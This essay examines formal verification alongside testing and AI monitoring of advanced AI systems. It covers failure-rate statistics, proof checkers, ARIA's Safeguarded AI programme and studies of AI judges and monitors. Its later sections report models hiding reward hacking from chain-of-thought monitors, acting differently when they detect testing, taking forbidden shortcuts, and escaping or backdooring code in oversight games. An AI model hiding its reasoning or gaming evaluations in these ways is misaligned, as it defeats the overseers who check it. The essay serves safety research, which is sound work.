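# Formal verification alongside empirical oversight of advanced AI: what proofs can and cannot certify

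## Testing and proof: two kinds of evidence

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case covered by stated assumptions. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that advanced AI systems will need it too. Developers currently judge these systems mainly by empirical oversight, which means observing what a system does through tests, audits and monitoring. This includes automated oversight, in which AI models act as judges, critics or monitors, and adversarial testing, in which people or AI deliberately search for failures. These methods examine only a sample of the system's behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues object that a sample can miss a serious failure even after months of work.

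A test shows whether the system's output was acceptable for one particular input. A proof covers every case in a defined set because it is based on how the system is built rather than on a record of its past behaviour.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrated the difference with a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and he calculated in *Notes on Structured Programming* that trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right. Dijkstra concluded that sampling a black box can reveal errors but can never show that there are none, and that ruling them out requires reasoning about the box's internal structure.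 The problem gets worse as programs grow. Dijkstra noted in *Structured programming*, a working document of August 1969, that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability at most pᴺ. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be right, therefore has at most about a 37% chance of being right.

Testing and proof overlap more than Dijkstra's remark suggests. When there are few possible inputs, testing them all amounts to a proof. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* also describes a mixed method, in which a programmer proves that if a function works for one input in a class, it works for the whole class, and then tests one input from each class. A single failed test also disproves the claim that there are no failures.

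### The form of a certificate

Anyone who wants to verify something needs three things in mathematical form. The system is the object under examination, for example the software that controls a car's emergency brake. The environment is everything the system interacts with: the rest of the car, the road, other drivers. The specification is the exact statement of the property to prove, for example that the car always keeps a set distance from any object. A successful verification yields a certificate, meaning a proof or other checkable evidence, and every certificate has the same general form:

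> System S has property P for all inputs in X, provided assumptions A hold.

Here P is the specification. X and A both describe the environment. X is the set of inputs it may send to the system, and A contains the proof's other assumptions, such as those about the physics of braking and the behaviour of the processor.

A very small program shows what each part contributes. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. Each round calculates the midpoint between two positions, *low* and *high*, usually as (low + high) / 2, rounded down. Jon Bentley proved a program with this calculation correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, and then tested it. Bloch, a software engineer at Google, reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the program contained a bug that had gone unnoticed for two decades.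 He had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

The trouble is that the integers in question have 32 bits and stop at 2,147,483,647, or 2³¹ − 1. When low + high exceeds that limit the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the midpoint falls outside the list. Bentley's reasoning was right for the integers of mathematics and wrong for those of the machine. The fault lay in A. Changing one part of the claim at a time shows how much depends on each:

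| System S | Property P | Inputs X | Assumptions A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (low + high) / 2 | Result is the average, rounded down | 0 ≤ low ≤ high | Integers have no upper limit | True |
| (low + high) / 2 | Result is the average, rounded down | 0 ≤ low ≤ high | 32-bit integers that wrap round | False |
| (low + high) / 2 | Result is the average, rounded down | 0 ≤ low ≤ high < 2³⁰ | 32-bit integers that wrap round | True |
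| (low + high) / 2 | Result never exceeds high | 0 ≤ low ≤ high | 32-bit integers that wrap round | True |
| low + (high − low) / 2 | Result is the average, rounded down | 0 ≤ low ≤ high | 32-bit integers that wrap round | True |
| low + (high − low) / 2 | Result is the average, rounded down | low ≤ high, negatives allowed | 32-bit integers that wrap round | False |

The faulty line satisfies the property in the fourth row, that its result never exceeds high, because a negative number is below high. A certificate for that property would be true but useless to anyone who wanted a working search. The last row fails because subtracting a negative number can also overflow, for instance with low = −2 and high = 2,147,483,647.

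Bloch's first fix for C and C++ also rested on a faulty assumption. It added two signed integers and relied on the result of overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined. A reader pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the post in 2008.

The proof for the repaired line is short. Since low is at least 0 and high is at least low, the difference high − low lies between 0 and high, so the subtraction cannot overflow. Half of that difference, rounded down, lies between 0 and high − low. Adding low therefore gives a number between low and high, so the addition cannot overflow either, and the machine's answer agrees with exact arithmetic. The proof covers about 2.3 quintillion pairs of positions, which would take a computer about 73 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

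### Solvers, verifiers and proof checkers

A solver is a program that automates reasoning of this kind. The user gives it the conditions in X and A together with the *negation* of P, and the solver looks for values that satisfy all of them. Any it finds are a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. If it establishes that none exist, the property holds throughout X. Levent Erkok demonstrates this on the midpoint line in Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, part of the manual for a verification library. The solver returns low = high = 2,147,483,647 for the original line, where these values produce a midpoint of −1. It finds no overflow in the repaired line and proves the value correct.

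A tool that delivers such verdicts is called a verifier, and how far users can rely on it depends on whether it is sound and complete. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. The computer scientist Yannis Smaragdakis defines soundness in his lecture slides as meaning that the claim implies the truth. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes stops without an answer or raises a false alarm.

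A sound tool is not necessarily useful. As Meyer points out in *Soundness and Completeness*, a tool that rejects every program is perfectly sound, but nobody would use it. For sufficiently general questions about programs, Rice's theorem rules out any tool that is both sound and complete. The theorem concerns tools that must handle every possible program, so it does not prevent a verifier from settling the question for a particular program, and verifiers do so for very large classes of programs. When a tool cannot have both properties, Meyer would rather give up completeness, since a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm. But programmers stop using a tool that produces too many false alarms.

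Whether a tool is sound or complete also depends on which claims it is supposed to certify. Suppose a tool wrongly reports that a piece of code is unreachable. If the tool only warns programmers about untidy code, the mistake is a false alarm, and the tool is incomplete. If a compiler uses the report to delete the code, the same mistake makes the analysis unsound.

Solvers are large and complicated programs, and may themselves have bugs. One remedy is to make the tool write out its proof in full and pass it to a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk on why this works: a proof may run to several megabytes while the program that checks it stays small. Lean, a widely used language for machine-checked proofs, follows this design. Its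 core, the kernel, checks finished proofs, and users do not have to trust the much larger body of code that helped to find them, as ammkrn explains in *What is the kernel?*

Proof is not always the better tool. A full proof takes far more effort than a handful of tests, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* therefore argues that a little testing may find a real bug, while a little verification often yields nothing. It is harder to say how much anyone may conclude when the tests find no bug.

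### The arithmetic of clean tests

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and a tester draws n uses independently at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were higher, n uses without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

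Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that the randomness comes from the inputs it receives from its environment.

Ten thousand clean tests thus leave a bound of 0.0003. A system used a million times a day could have that record and still fail 300 times a day, or it might never fail. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered aircraft-style requirements of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They found that 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

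Testing takes less time when the software can run faster than real time. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing for the same requirement if a tester could test each input in a tenth of a second. But somebody must still decide whether each output was right. At a minute per output, one person would need about 5,700 years without a break to judge three billion outputs, which is one attraction of having AI models do the judging.

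Some statisticians object to using the bound as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later predictions and decisions, and recommends starting from what is already known about the system. The objection is a strong one, because a buyer who ranked two systems with no observed failures by their upper bounds would only be ranking them by how long each had been tested. But little may be known about a new kind of AI system, in which case the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's initial assumptions.

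The arithmetic also has conditions, which Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insist on reading strictly in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Trials must be independent. The testers must detect every failure, since any they miss counts as a success. Future inputs must follow the same distribution as the tested ones, which Ladkin and Littlewood take to mean identical, not just similar. In their example, one particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. That combination never appears in the supplier's operating records. If it occasionally occurs in the customer's plant, the software will occasionally fail there, whatever its record elsewhere.

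The binary search bug fits the same pattern, since failures were common in X but rare in use. About half of the permitted pairs of positions make the original line overflow, so tests drawn evenly from X would have exposed the bug almost immediately. It lasted because overflow requires a list of roughly a billion entries, which was inconceivable when Bentley wrote, and it became a practical problem only when computers could hold lists that long.

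An AI system may itself change the distribution of inputs it faces. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without trouble. (The 3/n rule would bound its failure rate at three per million miles.) If human drivers learn that such cars always give way and start to drive more aggressively around them, the car's record no longer represents the conditions it faces. The bound also doesn't cover attacks, because it assumes that inputs are drawn at random, and an attacker can search for the one bad input in a billion. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a system that recognises a test and behaves differently during it, so that clean results show only how it behaves when tested.

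A proof avoids these difficulties because a property that holds for every input in X holds regardless of how often each input occurs or who chooses it. The system can still fail if a real input lies outside X, an assumption in A is false, or P was the wrong property to prove.

### Verification and validation

Engineers treat that last possibility separately. They use verification to check that a system meets its specification, and validation to check that the specification is the right one. NASA's software handbook describes validation as making sure that the right behaviours have been defined. No proof checker can do this, since it compares a proof with a formal statement, not the statement with what people meant by it. The Lean reference manual notes that Lean's own checks are meaningful only if the formal theorem corresponds to its intended informal meaning.

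Suppose a programmer specifies only that the midpoint must lie between low and high. A line of code that always returns low satisfies this, and the resulting search still finds every number in the list. But it checks the entries one at a time, so searching a billion entries can take a billion steps, while a proper binary search takes about thirty. The verification is correct, but the specification omits speed, which is the reason for using binary search. A requirement such as "never cause harm to a human" is hard even to specify, because neither "cause" nor "harm" has an easy mathematical definition.

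Running the slow search once on a long list would expose the omission, but rereading the proof would not. Bloch similarly concluded from Bentley's program that even a program proved correct has to be tested.

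## The proposal to combine automated oversight, adversarial testing and proof

Bloch's advice to test even a proved program concerned a single function. Several research groups now propose something similar for whole AI systems. AI models would monitor the systems, people and machines would attack them to find flaws, and proofs would cover whatever can be proved.

Two documents from July 2026 cover all three methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its priorities include red-teaming (adversarial testing by skilled attackers), formal verification, monitoring and "scalable oversight", in which less capable overseers supervise more capable AI systems. All of these can supply evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.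 In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using their own tools. They recommend limits on agents' actions, formal verification, continuous monitoring, and attack modelling backed by red-team exercises. They expect these measures to complement one another, since no single measure is likely to address every risk.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, proposed the combination slightly earlier. It asked for an interface where people could review proofs, red-team a system and monitor it while it ran.

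These documents mostly list the methods, with little explanation of why they should be combined. Other writers do give reasons, but they disagree about how much to rely on proof.

### How much should rest on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely almost entirely on proof. They consider training better behaviour into a model valuable but inadequate, and their subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their scheme extends proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Computer chips would run only code that has such a proof, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check for one before acting. The AI that writes the code and the proof may remain inscrutable. Tegmark and Omohundro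 do not expect the powerful programs that people finally deploy to be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Networks would discover the algorithms, and AI would then rewrite them as ordinary code.

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with terrorists who use AI to design a virus. The attack would have to pass checks at the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drone meant to spread the virus. They say it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. It is much harder to state formally that a molecule is safe for humans, which the design software would have to establish.

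The claim that this is the only path also needs qualifying. If a guarantee means a proof, only proof can give one, but it does not follow that unproved systems will fail. The repaired midpoint calculation, for example, was just as correct before anyone proved it. Tegmark and Omohundro add that where no proof of safety exists, a malicious AGI will very likely find a vulnerability. This prediction about attackers may be right, but it does not follow logically from the absence of a proof.

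Both men also signed the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which takes a more gradual view. It defines a *guaranteed safe AI* system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The definition sets three conditions:

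- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee. This can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited computation.
- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where feasible.

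One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain security holes. The world model needs to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is an AI that diagnoses patients, for which the world model would have to describe the human body. The same definition covers both, but translation is close to existing practice, while diagnosis is far from it.

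Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests: improvised, then standardised, then randomly varied |
| 4–5 | Attacks the system automatically, at level 5 with a view of its internal states |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran for ever, at level 7 starting where failures seem likeliest |
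| 8 | Does the same, and also bounds how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which a formal proof may put at zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Adversarial testing and proof are therefore on the same scale, and a developer can move up it gradually. The paper puts strong guarantees at level 8 and above, but its definition of "guaranteed safe" also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit, which belong to levels 6 and 7. A system could therefore meet the definition based on an estimate whose current error nobody can bound.

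A third version starts from the work that AI produces. Von Hippel (2026), in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, takes the term "scalable formal oversight" from Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono and uses it for any attempt to box in an AI by formal means. He argues that people will need to audit what AI models produce, because the models are becoming very capable and people may never manage to align them with human wishes. In a shorter letter, *Proofs, Not Prayers*, he imagines asking an AI for a calculator app and then for a proof, checked by a proof checker, that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. The method doesn't depend on which model wrote the app, and it also applies to monitors that enforce limits on an agent's actions.

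Von Hippel isn't proposing to add proof to every existing form of oversight. He counts some kinds of automated testing among the serious methods, but he has no faith in AI models as judges, since the judges may themselves contain hidden backdoors. He also lists what his own approach cannot do. It wouldn't stop a model from teaching somebody to make a chemical weapon, because the harm lies in what the text means to its reader. (He has an interest in the field: he co-founded Benchify, a company that translates informal requirements into formal ones.)

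The two July documents give proof a narrower role. The 2025 Singapore Consensus gave guaranteed safety by design its own subsection. The 2026 edition covers it in a short passage on quantitative verification, where Casper and Mindermann write that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable AI models. The 2025 edition contained nearly the same warning, so the change need not mean that experts have lost confidence in the idea. Both editions suggest proving properties of the code that AI writes, the software around a model, and the measures that contain the model.

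Gekker and colleagues also want proofs about the model's surroundings. These would show that an agent cannot send more than a set amount of data to outside networks, that processes stay isolated from one another, and that activity logs are complete. Such proofs limit what an agent can do if it tries something harmful, but they don't establish what it is trying to do.

### Testing the argument

Put together, these writings suggest an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

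1. Tests and monitors see only a sample of a system's behaviour, so they miss failures that are rare or that somebody provokes deliberately.
2. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow.
3. An AI may win over a human or AI judge, but it cannot talk a proof checker into accepting a faulty proof.
4. A proof covers only what somebody has formalised, so other harms have to be found by observation.
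5. Each method therefore fills a gap that another leaves, and developers should use all three.

There is good evidence that testing a sample of a system's behaviour misses failures. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which attackers found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in production. Dalrymple and colleagues point to an even harder case, in which someone builds a backdoor into a model that, without the trigger, is as hard to find as a code is to break. More tests of the same kind would hardly help. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI regulation demands, concludes that no behavioural test or red-team exercise, however well done, can establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

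Formal proof may not be the only way to fill the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that adversarial tests give stronger evidence than random ones, and that understanding a system's mechanism gives stronger evidence still. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The example supports their view that engineers need theory as well as trials. But it shows the value of understanding loads and materials, and provides little evidence about machine-checked proof.

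The second premise is true by definition, and the practical difficulty is finding useful proofs. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that advocates promise zero failure rates for complex AI systems in the physical world, when rough estimates would be a more reasonable aim. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the choice between these two aims a false one. A proof can show that two subsystems never run at the same time, that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating, or only that an estimate will become correct if the computation runs long enough.

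This reply makes the programme more realistic but weakens the premise. The essay concedes that an estimate of the last kind may still omit a whole class of failures when somebody has to act on it. The claim about every case holds only for the first two kinds.

The case for a proof checker, which nobody can persuade, is stronger. Its users do not have to trust whatever found the proof, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that this is true even if a misaligned AI found it. An AI judge lacks this independence. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and fall for the same attacks. If two monitors each miss one attack in 100, one in 10,000 gets past both when their errors are independent, but one in 100 does when they miss the same attacks. Gekker and colleagues therefore prefer human review, hardware limits or formal verification to having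 one agent check another.

But a checker accepts only formal statements, which a person or a program has to produce. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) notes that conventional formal monitoring assumes statements with a definite meaning that the monitor can observe directly, whereas language models produce free text that needs interpretation. *FormalJudge* (2026) therefore uses a language model to extract facts from the record of what an agent did, and a solver to check those facts against formal rules. The paper describes the result as immune to persuasion, which is true of the solver but not of the language model. If an agent's log misleads the language model into extracting the claim that a customer approved a payment when nobody did, the solver will apply the rules correctly to that false claim and clear the agent.

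An AI might also attack the checker. Von Hippel counts this among the flaws in his argument, and he and Quinn Dougherty have been searching for ways to make Lean accept a proof of a false statement. Even if an AI cannot influence the checker, it may still influence the people who decide what to prove.

Everyone in this debate accepts that formalisation has limits. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, suggests having a human check the question and the verifier check the answer. Advocates and critics disagree about how much of the world they can describe formally, and Tegmark and Omohundro believe that even social systems can be modelled precisely. If they are right, there is less need for observation.

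These premises show that each method has gaps, but the conclusion also requires the gaps to lie in different places, which the premises don't show. A harm will get past all three methods if nobody thought to specify it, it is too rare to turn up in tests, and AI monitors don't recognise it. The methods can also interfere with one another. Casper and Mindermann warn that training a system on its monitors' verdicts risks making the monitors less reliable.

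The argument for combining methods is strongest where one method protects something another depends on. In Dalrymple's 2024 plan, a monitor compares incoming data with the mathematical model behind a proof, so that operators learn when an assumption has stopped holding. A more cautious backup controller can then take over. Proof can also support monitoring, since the verified logs that Gekker and colleagues want would provide assurance that a monitor's record is complete. The case for these combinations does not assume that three imperfect methods add up to safety, and how far different kinds of evidence add up is a separate and harder question.

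### Diverted effort and false confidence

Critics also object that proof takes money and talent away from methods that already work. A ranking of AI security measures by Gekker and colleagues, made with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, gives them some support. Formal verification ranked ninth for importance but was not among the ten most cost-effective measures. Standards for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, though they were not among the ten most important measures.

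That is a small group, and the ranking covers security rather than AI safety as a whole. Several of the authors also disclose a stake in the outcome. Some work for a company that sells red-teaming, and one co-founded a start-up whose product fits the advice on formal verification. In any case, a lower return per pound doesn't show that a field receives too much funding. Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that quantitative guarantees attracted very little research effort, even by the standards of AI safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues for including the approach in a mixed portfolio, combined with current methods.

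A stronger version of the objection is that the research could do harm, because better tools for proving code correct may produce more capable coding agents, including misaligned ones. A reader raised this with von Hippel, who shares the worry. He expects AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years whatever he does, and would rather have formal methods ready by then, but he admits that he may be "disastrously wrong". The concern is plausible, since ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) presents it as an advantage that AI companies could use the programme's verification tools and examples to train their next models.

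Dickson also warns that proofs can create false confidence. His example is the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but none about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor would not make the software fail. Anyone who heard only that the lander was "formally verified" could easily have thought the guarantee covered more. In a reply to Dickson's essay, Omohundro agreed with most of his specific points but not with his conclusions. Omohundro expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI that is much better at mathematics.

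Defenders of proof usually say that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that proof at least makes them explicit. This helps people who read the assumptions, but does little for a minister or customer who hears only the word "guaranteed". People can also read too much into tests. *Position* argues that regulators routinely accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence for properties that no such test can establish. With either method, the safeguard is to publish the claim together with its conditions.

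### ARIA and the gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put public money into guaranteed safe AI through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. Dalrymple, lead author of the paper that defined "guaranteed safe AI", was the programme's first director.

His 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. Building one would take three kinds of work:

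1. AI models would help experts write an auditable mathematical model of the task and its surroundings, together with a specification.
2. Other models would search for proofs that the system stays within set probabilities of harm, and a proof checker would examine the results.
3. Further training would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify.

Dalrymple meant the programme to answer three doubts: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe AI could not compete with an ordinary one, and that nobody would use it. Early applications might include balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

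Dalrymple also hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus that people could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival states and companies would have reason to cooperate if this route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the competition to choose a team for the main machine-learning work. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA that each new frontier model over the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have selected nobody. ARIA would instead build better tools for frontier models to use. The first demonstration he had in mind was a formally verified firewall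 to protect the internet connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely.

The current plan dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the new programme director, writes that ARIA has moved the £18m set aside for machine learning to tooling. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. HACMS, an American defence programme, had already shown in that field that verified software could withstand sustained red-teaming, even on a manned helicopter. The plan also includes tools for scalable oversight and run-time monitoring. Ammann lists how far AI can speed up this work as an open question, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

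ARIA described its conviction as "unchanged", but a funder's statement about its own programme is weak evidence. The reasons for the change are better evidence. General-purpose models improved faster than planned, which fits one of the original assumptions, that AI would make proofs easier to produce. The hope of a consensus has less support. Without one, a company can still deploy an unverified AI next to somebody else's verified firewall. Better defences limit the damage, but they don't put a gatekeeper in front of that AI.

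We can learn little from the change about whether a gatekeeper would work, because ARIA cancelled the competition before any team could try to show that a trained network with provable safety limits can outperform the systems now in use. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems later, including a controller, monitor and backup that engineers certify as a unit. For now the programme concentrates on software, where specifications are easier to write. Work on software would not reveal whether the first plan's more ambitious claims were wrong.

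## What automated oversight and adversarial testing can establish

ARIA's programme runs until late 2027, but developers have to decide now whether a model is fit to use, and they rely mostly on observation to do so. AI models do a growing share of the observing, as judges, critics and monitors. A judge scores or ranks finished work, and a high score shows that the work meets the judge's standard, which may not be the user's. A critic looks for a particular flaw and points to it, so that a person can check that one point. If it finds nothing, the work may still contain flaws that this critic cannot detect. A monitor watches a system while it runs, and the absence of an alert shows only that nothing in the record triggered one.

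An upper limit on the failure rate calculated from clean tests has to account for failures the overseer misses. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses and the overseer detects a fraction d of those failures. Each use then raises an alarm with probability pd, so after n independent uses without an alarm, the 3/n limit applies to pd, and the limit on p is 3/(nd). With 10,000 clean results and an overseer that detects half of all failures, the limit doubles from 0.0003 to 0.0006, which is tolerable. But d is an average over many kinds of failure. If the overseer never detects a particular kind, d is zero for that kind, and no number of clean results can put a limit on how often it occurs.

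### Judges that mark their own work

Developers often have one model judge the output of another from the same family, or even its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested what this does to the verdicts. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from its own model with the average rank from the other seven:

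> Bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

If outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is two places. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that writes well does not appear biased merely for ranking its own answers highly. The bias averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

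Hiding the authors' names didn't remove the bias, and revealing them reduced it slightly. The bias may arise because author and judge share the same errors. A model that learned a wrong dose in training will write that dose in its answer and accept it when marking. Shared errors of this kind can produce the bias without any favouritism, and they are just as bad for oversight.

Other studies find a less uniform pattern. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much apparent self-preference comes from poor judgement on hard questions. When it compared judges with others of similar ability, the measured bias on a set of mathematics problems fell by almost 99% on average, though a clear bias remained on a multiple-choice test. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found significant bias in 17 of 20 models, but nine of them marked their own work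 down. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found in an experiment with short stories that the character a judge acquired in training shifted its scores, while its preference for its own model family was slight.

Poor judgement alone can't explain the medical result. A judge that ranked at random would put weak answers too high and strong ones too low, yet the models with the strongest answers also favoured their own. Together, the studies suggest that bias measured on one task poorly predicts bias on another, so developers need to test each judge on the kind of work it will mark.

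The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model that falls short of a standard may also be a poor judge of whether other work meets it.

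### What monitors can and cannot see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. Training can easily spoil this evidence, as Google's analysis *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) shows. During training, a penalty for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, reached a model's written reasoning.

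Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and contributed to no production model. As it went on, terms connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although it is only one pair of runs.

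A monitor that relied on open mentions of hacking could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. Counting the telltale words would have suggested a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

A monitor that sees everything may still record unrepresentative behaviour if the model has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checks for this in its automated audits. An investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a definite choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, against 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness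 changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount a clean audit.

A small experiment suggests that the discount could be large. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), adding one sentence telling the model that its surroundings were part of a benchmark reduced the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. An auditor who had seen only the attempts with that sentence would have underestimated the rate without it almost fivefold. The sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work was done in a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

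### When the overseer is the weaker model

Overseers may also have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this with games between a Guard, which plays the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Language models of different strengths played each other, and each received an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven.

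There were four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

Engels and colleagues fitted curves relating skill at each game to general ability. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer if developers could use intermediate models, each supervising the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

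| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate does best because judges improved with general ability, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than inspectors did, but the gain came from producing more working backdoors rather than from concealing them better.

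The exact percentages deserve little weight because they are projections from fitted curves, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The backdoors were also simpler than real ones, and the simulated escape was very different from a real one. The difference between the games is more informative. At the same gap in ability, oversight was about five times as likely to succeed in Debate as in Backdoor Code. But this version of Debate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

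### A theorem about debate

Debate also has the most developed theory. It is attractive because the person judging needs to understand very little. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and another criticizes it. The critic says that a certain function returns a wrong value, the author defends it, and the argument narrows to which version of a library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

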